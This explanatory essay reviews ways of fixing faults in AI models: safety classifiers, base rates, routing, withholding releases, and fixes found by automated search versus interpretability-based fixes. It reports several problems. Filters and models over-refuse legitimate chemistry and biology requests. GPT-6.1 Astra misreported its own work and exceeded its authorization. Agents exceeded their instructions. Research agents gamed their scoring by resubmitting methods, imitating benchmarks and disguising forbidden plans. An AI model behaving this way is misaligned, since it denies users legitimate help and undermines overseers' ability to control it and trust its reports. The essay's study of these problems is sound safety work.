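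With these thresholds, the guarded model blocked over 95% of attacks in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. The classifiers refused an additional 0.38% of 5,000 real conversations and raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%. The increase in refusals amounts to about 19 conversations, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.2% to 0.55%. This system covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues used the same method for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, the false-positive rate on real traffic was about 1.74%. Each subject a developer adds to a filter is likely to cause more false refusals.

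Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made the filter much cheaper by checking exchanges in two stages. A cheap first stage examines everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a more careful classifier, which makes the final decision. The average cost per exchange is

C = c₁ + q·c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages and q is the share of exchanges that the first stage passes on. Let the careful classifier cost 1 unit. A small classifier a third of its size that passes on 10% gives C ≈ 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The final system replaces the small classifier with a probe, which reuses activations that the model has already computed and so costs almost nothing. The probe passes on about 5.5% of exchanges, which gives C ≈ 0.055, about an eighth as much.

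| System | Computing cost relative to the older design | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate classifiers for request and answer | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages, with a small classifier first | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe first | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4 and cuts refusals by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. That comparison overstates the improvement from the new design, because the table lists a refusal rate of only 0.073% for the older one, which makes the drop about a third. The two intermediate systems refused even less than the final one. Part of the difference between 0.38% and 0.073% probably comes from stricter limits on false refusals,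 since Cunningham and colleagues set the older design's thresholds to refuse only 0.1% of a public collection of conversations. A developer can lower any filter's refusal rate by moving its threshold, so the rate means little without the share of attacks caught at the same threshold.

A filter with a low overall refusal rate can also refuse many legitimate requests from a few users. The 2025 classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, but 26% of those in GPQA, which are closer to what a working chemist would ask. If one request in a thousand is like the GPQA questions, wrongly blocking 26% of them adds only 0.026 percentage points to the overall refusal rate, but the chemists who send them have about a quarter of these requests refused.

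Newer models can show the same pattern. *BioFirewall* (2026) measured how often Claude models refused to assess biological sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of the toxins but also 37.6% of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 was far more selective, refusing 76.4% of the toxins and 6.6% of the harmless sequences. These refusals could come from the models' training or from a filter around them. A developer can correct a filter by moving a threshold or adding permitted topics, but a model that has learned to refuse needs more training.

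### Why most blocks can be wrong

Even an accurate filter makes mostly wrong blocks if the thing it looks for is rare enough. Let p be the share of requests that are harmful, t the share of these that the filter catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it blocks by mistake. The share of blocks that are right is

p·t / [p·t + (1 − p)·f].

Suppose 1,000 of a million requests (0.1%) are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of these stops 950. If it also blocks 0.5% of the other 999,000, it stops 4,995 harmless requests, so only about 16% of the 5,945 requests it blocks are harmful. To raise that share to 90% with the same catch rate, the developer would have to reduce the false-block rate from 0.5% to about 0.01%.

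An explanation of the fault can show where a filter is needed. For instance, the OLMo 2 model in the study by Xiao and Aranguri almost always refused harmful requests unless they included a formatting instruction. A filter for that model could ignore requests without one, since the model already refuses almost all the harmful ones.

Suppose an investigation finds that 90% of the harmful requests occur in a context that makes up 2% of the traffic. If the filter runs only in that context, it examines 20,000 requests, of which 900 are harmful. It catches 855 of these and blocks about 96 harmless ones, so 90% of the requests it blocks are harmful. But it misses 145 harmful requests, compared with 50 if it ran on all traffic.

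| Where the filter applies | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 950 | 4,995 | 16% |
| The narrow context, which contains 90% of the harm | 855 | 96 | 90% |
| The same, with a false-block rate of 5% instead of 0.5% | 855 | 955 | 47% |
| The narrow context, which contains only half of the harm | 475 | 98 | 83% |

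The third row is often more realistic than the second, because harmless requests in the suspicious context resemble the harmful ones and the filter is more likely to confuse the two. Even so, 47% is about three times as good as 16%, and four fifths fewer users are wrongly refused.

The fourth row shows the result when the explanation is wrong about where the harm occurs. The filter misses more than half of the harmful requests, but 83% of the requests it blocks are harmful, so anyone who reviews only the blocked requests will think it works well. The developer can detect the mistake only by also looking outside the chosen context. One way is to run the filter on a sample of the remaining traffic without blocking anything, then read what it would have blocked. Cunningham and colleagues measured their final system this way on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

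The system flagged 0.05% of queries, or 500 in a million. Anthropic's summary calls this the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, which includes any correct blocks. The false-refusal rate can therefore be no higher than about 0.05%, but someone would have to read and label the 500 blocked queries to find out how many were blocked correctly.

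### Sending a request to another model

A false alarm does less harm if it leads to a different model instead of a refusal. In the two-stage filter, the probe sends 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage and the system refuses 0.05%, so more than 99% of the flagged exchanges continue as normal. With routing, a different model writes the answer. In the example above, the 4,995 wrongly suspected users would get an answer from a more cautious or older model. If that answer is nearly as good, the developer can use a much less precise rule.

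Instead of a full rollback, OpenAI could in principle have used routing for GPT-4o too, sending conversations about personal matters to the previous version and keeping the update for programming. It would have had to run two models and reliably recognise personal conversations, including those that begin as something else. Some flattery would also have remained, because a model can flatter users about a business plan or an essay as much as about a personal problem. A rollback is simpler and safer when a fault is this widespread.

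A developer can instead decide which users get access to a capability. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra for more safety tests and then limited the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to a small group of trusted testers. Vetting partly avoids the base-rate problem, since few vetted users are likely to have harmful aims. But honest security researchers outside the group can't get the help, however harmless their request is.

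### Holding a model back

A developer can't roll back a model once people have downloaded its weights, because it can't recall the copies. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave this as a reason for delaying the company's open-weight model in July 2025 to run more safety tests. System prompts and filters offer little protection for such a model either, because whoever runs it can remove them. The developer therefore has to decide before the release whether the model's side effects are acceptable.

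OpenAI made a similar decision about a model it could have withdrawn later. On 28 September 2026, it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest than its direct predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to act without permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

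The predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had done well on the second point. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI's statement about GPT-6.1 doesn't give the size of the regression, so outsiders can't judge how much worse GPT-6.1 was.

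Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the problem as a trade-off in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. She said a model has to stay within its authority and still avoid "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 was less lazy than earlier models, but its honesty and respect for limits had worsened by more than the company would accept.

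OpenAI doesn't explain why it withheld the model instead of adding an instruction or a filter, but both would have been weak remedies here. An instruction to ask for permission works only if the model follows it, and one of this model's faults was that it didn't stay within its instructions. A filter on actions would need information about what each user had authorised. The model was also dishonest, so a user who relied on its report of its work may not notice that anything went wrong. Restoring the old model stopped the flattery in GPT-4o, but an agent can delete a file or break into a system before anyone can roll it back.

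Withholding the model affected users relatively little, since they could still use GPT-6 Astra. It also left some of the danger in place, because many of the agent incidents made public in 2026 involved internal models that OpenAI never meant to release. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI had paused the training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions.

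OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), the company extended its monitoring and tightened its filters on dangerous requests because of the model's abilities in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI development. These controls address misuse and don't show whether OpenAI repaired the two faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. To check that directly, we would need results from the same honesty and authorisation tests for GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2.

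## Do explanations lead to better fixes than trial and error?

No one seems to have tested this directly yet by having two teams repair the same faults with equal resources, with only one team knowing the cause. The best evidence for trial and error is a 2026 experiment in which AI agents repaired ten known faults through repeated attempts. The evidence for explanations is more scattered. Some explanations have helped researchers choose a kind of fix or make it last, but knowing where a behaviour is located in a model has been a poor guide to where to intervene.

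### The two positions

Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that developers who don't know what causes a failure can only mitigate it by trial and error. A model can receive a practically unlimited variety of inputs, so a finite set of tests exposes only symptoms. If a developer suppresses those symptoms on the tested prompts without knowing what produced them, the model may pass an audit and then fail after a minor update.

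On the opposing view, a developer with good metrics doesn't need a theory, and can instead try many fixes, discard those with unacceptable side effects and keep the one that scores best. Ciaperoni and colleagues reply that evaluation only describes a shift in behaviour, and can't predict the next shift or support a targeted fix.

This reply implies that fixes found by search should tend to fail on new kinds of prompts, in other models or after further training. Their own experiment includes no fix found by search, so it doesn't test this.

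### Ten faults repaired by search

Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested the first two predictions in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). The ten faults they studied included sycophancy, deception, social bias and compliance with jailbreaks, which are harmful requests worded to get round a model's safeguards. They used five open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters that already had these faults.

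For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the earlier results, proposed a training method and trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or use benchmark data, and they never saw the test questions.

Three to five benchmarks measured each fault. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the method closed:

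c = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n). A method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third therefore scores zero, while one that closes 30% on all three scores 30%. A separate check disqualified any method whose 95% confidence interval on MMLU, GSM8K or IFEval lay entirely below the original model's.

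For all ten faults, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents had never optimised for. The methods selected for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also did better than the original in almost every comparison made using Petri, a tool in which one language model invents scenarios and talks to the target model over several turns. Fixes found by search can therefore work on new prompts and in other models. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the fixes still work after extensive further training, so the prediction about updates remains open.

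The study also compared the agents with 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The researchers had up to eight hours to write each training proposal, and they submitted 30 proposals for seven of the faults. The best agent method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of search. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, and the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

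This comparison favours the agents. The human researchers never saw a result and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would overstate the true quality by about 8 points. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, but a few hours of debugging might have changed that. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. The audit results are more reliable because nobody used them to select a method.

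The agents also sometimes cheated. A monitor caught 39 cases among 1,601 proposed methods (2.4%) and may have missed others. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In others, the agent built training data that imitated a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the 39 was included in the reported results.

### What the search depended on

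The fixes generalised only when the agents had several benchmarks to satisfy. In one run, the agents optimised for a single benchmark of prompt injection, in which the text a model is processing contains hidden instructions. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but it closed 2.0% on a second and −11.9% on a third, where it made the model worse. Chen and colleagues then gave three teams one jailbreak benchmark each. Every team improved on its own benchmark, but the winning methods' average change on three unseen refusal benchmarks was close to zero.

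Ciaperoni and colleagues predict this failure, and measuring the fault in several forms avoided it. The main jailbreak experiment, for example, included role-play, reworded requests and strings of odd characters. Choosing such a set requires knowing the fault well. A developer who has just noticed a new fault may have only one crude metric, such as a count of the word "goblin".

The capability check tested three abilities with only 200 or 300 questions each. Scores on IFEval, which measures instruction following, fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, yet every method passed. The researchers estimated that a drop had to exceed about 11 to 13 points to fail. If instruction following hadn't changed and the ten comparisons were independent, all ten scores would fall by chance only about once in a thousand times. The comparisons aren't fully independent, because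 the ten faults share five original models, but some real loss is still likely. The repair for reward hacking also lowered the GSM8K score by 10 points. Many developers would reject a fix with losses of this size.

A longer experiment shows how much a search's result depends on its side-effect checks. Twelve agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in GLM-4-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model. Petri scored the models, and an extra check rejected those that refused harmless requests more than the original did. The best model to pass every check scored 21.6. Another scored 48.0 and was safer on nine of the ten behaviours, but it failed the over-refusal check, as did 69 of the 73 rejected models.

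Without the check for excessive refusal, the search would have ended with a model that scored more than twice as high but refused too much. Chen and colleagues added the check because they expected refusal to be the easiest way to raise the score. They had to foresee this side effect to test for it, and a search can still raise the score through side effects that nobody has thought to test for.

### Explanations inside the search

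The agents didn't work by blind trial and error either. Before each search, four other agents surveyed the literature, including research on why the fault arises. Every proposal then had to include an argument from first principles for why its method should work.

For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method started from the same diagnosis. Gemma-2-2B states a fact correctly when asked neutrally but contradicts it under pressure, such as when the user offers a tip for a pleasing answer. The human proposal cited an experiment in which copying the model's activations from an unpressured prompt into a pressured one raised its resistance to pressure from 49% to 86%. This suggests that the model still has the knowledge and that pressure only changes what it reports. If so, teaching it more facts would not help, and the fix is to train it to give the same answer with and without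 pressure.

A model trained to resist pressure may learn to contradict anything the user adds. The agent also addressed this likely side effect by building pairs of examples that differed only in whether they contained a true or a false statement. The model had to affirm the true statement and correct the false one. The method closed 82% of the gap.

For sycophancy, Chen and colleagues repeated the search with limits on what the agents could use.

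| What the agents could use | Best share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on public data, unchanged | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on any data they could build | 4.5% |
| The same, plus a KL term that trains the model towards a frozen copy of itself | 18.7% |
| Any method | 26.4% |

In this case, the training objective mattered much more than the data. In the unrestricted run, 74% of the methods also used activation steering, typically to produce a less sycophantic version of the model for the target to imitate. The agents had adopted a tool from research into how models work. Each row is a single run on one small model, so the ranking may not hold for other faults.

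In another test, thirty runs in which the agents started from one of the human ideas did about as well as thirty without one. However, the agents in both groups had read the same literature, and the ideas were general training proposals rather than findings about how a particular model had acquired its fault. The result is evidence that the agents needed little human direction, but it doesn't show that a diagnosis would have been useless to them.

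### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

Researchers who locate a behaviour inside a model often assume that the same place is the best one to change. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) tested this assumption for facts using causal tracing, whose results had motivated the editing methods ROME and MEMIT. In causal tracing, a researcher adds noise to the model's representation of a subject, such as "Eiffel Tower", so that the model no longer gives the right answer. The researcher then restores the original activations in one place at a time. The fact appears to be stored in the place where this best recovers the answer.

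For 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, tracing often pointed outside layers 4 to 9, for example to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Yet ROME and MEMIT changed such facts successfully by editing layers 4 to 9. Tracing results had almost no correlation with the success of an edit, whether it used these methods or ordinary fine-tuning. Hase and colleagues also tried other versions of the editing task. In one, tracing results were somewhat related to success, but the choice of layer predicted it far better. A developer would therefore do better to try a few layers and keep the best one than to trace each fact.

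One possible reason is that information passes through many layers before the model produces an answer. A change in an early layer can alter the answer even if a later layer contributes more to it in the unmodified model.

Hase and colleagues also point out that a successful edit at the suggested place doesn't show that edits work better where the localisation is stronger, or that this place is necessary or the best option. The steering of the medical model at layer 22 has the same limitation, because Ciaperoni and colleagues don't report steering that model at any other layer.

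*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that some ways of locating knowledge are much better than others. A component can have a large effect on one output without being the source of the knowledge. If a developer changes only that component, the model may still express the fact in another format, or recover it after a little retraining. The paper's method is to fine-tune the components where, according to an analysis of the model's mechanism, the fact first enters the computation. It reports that these edits were more robust to changes of format and to attempts to relearn the fact.

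The two findings are compatible, because Hase and colleagues measured whether an edit succeeded and the reply measured whether it lasted. Durability is the main benefit that Ciaperoni and colleagues claim for explanations, so the reply's finding is some of the most relevant evidence for their position. However, the finding concerns facts, which a model may store more compactly than a habit such as flattery.

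### Steering with known concepts

Sparse autoencoders seem well suited to targeted fixes, since their features come with readable descriptions. A developer could look for a feature labelled "flattery" and turn it down. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared this kind of steering with simpler methods on Gemma-2-2B and 9B. The task was the one that SteerScope later adopted, bringing a given concept into ordinary answers. The final score was the harmonic mean of three ratings from 0 to 2, for the concept (a), relevance to the request (b) and fluency (c),

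3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c),

or zero if any rating was zero. A fluent answer full of the concept therefore scores nothing if it ignores the user's request, so the benchmark counts some side effects.

*AxBench* found that prompting was best at steering, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at steering or at detecting concepts. Wu and colleagues' alternative, ReFT-r1, learns a single direction from examples and was competitive at both. SteerScope, which measured more side effects, also favoured a well-written prompt.

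Later research has improved on these results but hasn't clearly reversed them. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders perform almost as well as a fine-tuned LoRA adapter when researchers use labelled text to select and name the features. This suggests that part of the earlier failure came from poor labels, since a feature that detects flattery doesn't necessarily produce it.

In *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), an agent built steering directions from retrieved examples, without training. The researchers compared these with autoencoder features on ten of the concepts, using the feature whose label defined each concept. The retrieved directions scored 0.20 and the autoencoder features 0.02, both very low on a scale that runs to 2. Ratings for the concept alone were higher, at 0.78 and 0.42, so steering that brought in the concept probably often spoiled the rest of the answer.

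These contests leave out what may be the most useful part of an explanation. Every method is given the name of the concept in advance, whereas a developer with an unexplained fault has to find out what to change. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) makes this argument. It accepts that prompting and fine-tuning are better at producing a known concept, but recommends sparse autoencoders for finding concepts that nobody has thought to look for. On this view, an explanation should help the developer decide which behaviour or training signal to investigate, and the developer can then make the change with whichever tool does the least damage. In the goblin investigation, for example, the audit identified a reward and OpenAI simply removed it.

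### Does success in laboratory models carry over?

Researchers often test explanation methods on model organisms, which are models they have trained to have a known fault. They can then check an explanation against that fault, but training a fault into a model can also make it unusually easy to find.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The study ran each model and its original on 10,000 random texts and averaged the difference in their activations across the texts, separately for each of the first five tokens. Although the texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, the average difference often revealed its subject. When this difference was added to the activations of a model trained on risky financial advice, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and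 a physicist by recommending high-growth stocks.

An AI agent with access to these traces was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times as good at identifying specific details. The suspected cause of the traces is overfitting to a theme that all the training examples share. Removing the trace from the activations made the models worse on the fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace, but sometimes made the model learn the intended behaviour less well.

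Some of the 33 models had learned to give bad medical advice in a set-up that Ciaperoni and colleagues also used. The direction that Ciaperoni and colleagues found at layer 22 may therefore be clearer than one for a fault that arose during ordinary training, which covers thousands of subjects.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method matters. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They taught each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that nearly all versions showed it about equally often. They also made versions by distillation, training a fresh model of another type on the answers of a model that already had the quirk.

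One test used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles led to the correct quirk in 41.1% of cases for the directly trained models, 16.3% for the distilled models, and 10.8% for models that had acquired the quirk as part of a normal round of preference training. This last group is probably the closest to models with real faults. If so, most published success rates are too optimistic.

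The rankings of the training methods also changed with the quirk, the base model and the source of the training data. Mixing in unrelated data didn't reliably hide the quirk. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the quirk clearly harder to identify in two, made it easier in two and made little difference in four. All the models had about a billion parameters, and Szablewski and colleagues acknowledge that the quirks are simple stand-ins for faults such as deception. They measured whether someone could identify a quirk and didn't try to remove it, so a method that does badly on this test could still provide a useful steering direction.

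These results mainly weaken the case for methods that read a finished model's activations. Explanations from training records don't depend on traces in those activations. The reward audit for the goblins and the search through OLMo 2's preference data both concerned faults that nobody had planted.

The automated researchers also worked on faults the models already had, which is an advantage over most studies of explanations. Chen and colleagues then tried a model close to commercial use, an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tested over 50 sets of training data, the best of which had about 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released version. But the same kind of audit had guided the search, so the 65% may be too high, and it covers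 only the ten faults the researchers chose.

### What a fair test would compare

The closest existing comparisons cover only part of the question. For example, Xiao and Aranguri compared a probe with a language model judge when both removed the same number of preference pairs, but the two methods reduced the harmful behaviour by different amounts. In a full test, several teams could work with the same faulty model, training data and metrics, and one team would also receive an explanation of the fault.

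A fair comparison with trial and error has to count the compute used to find the explanation. Suppose each team has 75 GPU-hours and each attempt at a fix takes half a GPU-hour. A team that only searches gets 150 attempts. If the diagnosis takes 25 GPU-hours, the team that uses it gets 100. A third team could receive a plausible but false explanation. If it did as well as the team with the true one, the benefit would come from having a definite starting point rather than from knowing the cause.

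Each fix should then be adjusted to change the target behaviour by the same amount, for example from 40% to 15%, on prompts that no team has seen. Otherwise a stronger fix may look more harmful only because it changes the target behaviour more. A team that can't reach the agreed level has failed on the main task, even if its fix has no side effects.

The teams shouldn't know the tests for side effects in advance, since a search can find fixes whose side effects those tests miss. An open-ended audit could combine long conversations with a comparison of free-form answers, like the one Pope and colleagues' pipeline makes. The auditors shouldn't know which team made which model, and they should confirm each suspected side effect on new prompts. To test the claim about updates, the researchers would then give every repaired model the same further training and measure the fault again.

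The faults should include some that arose naturally and some that researchers planted in several different ways. For at least a few, the teams should start with only a vague complaint from users, because an explanation may help most in finding the right metric. Ten faults would be enough to detect only a large advantage. If explanations made no difference, one team or the other would still win eight or more of the ten about 11% of the time, and nine or more about 2% of the time.
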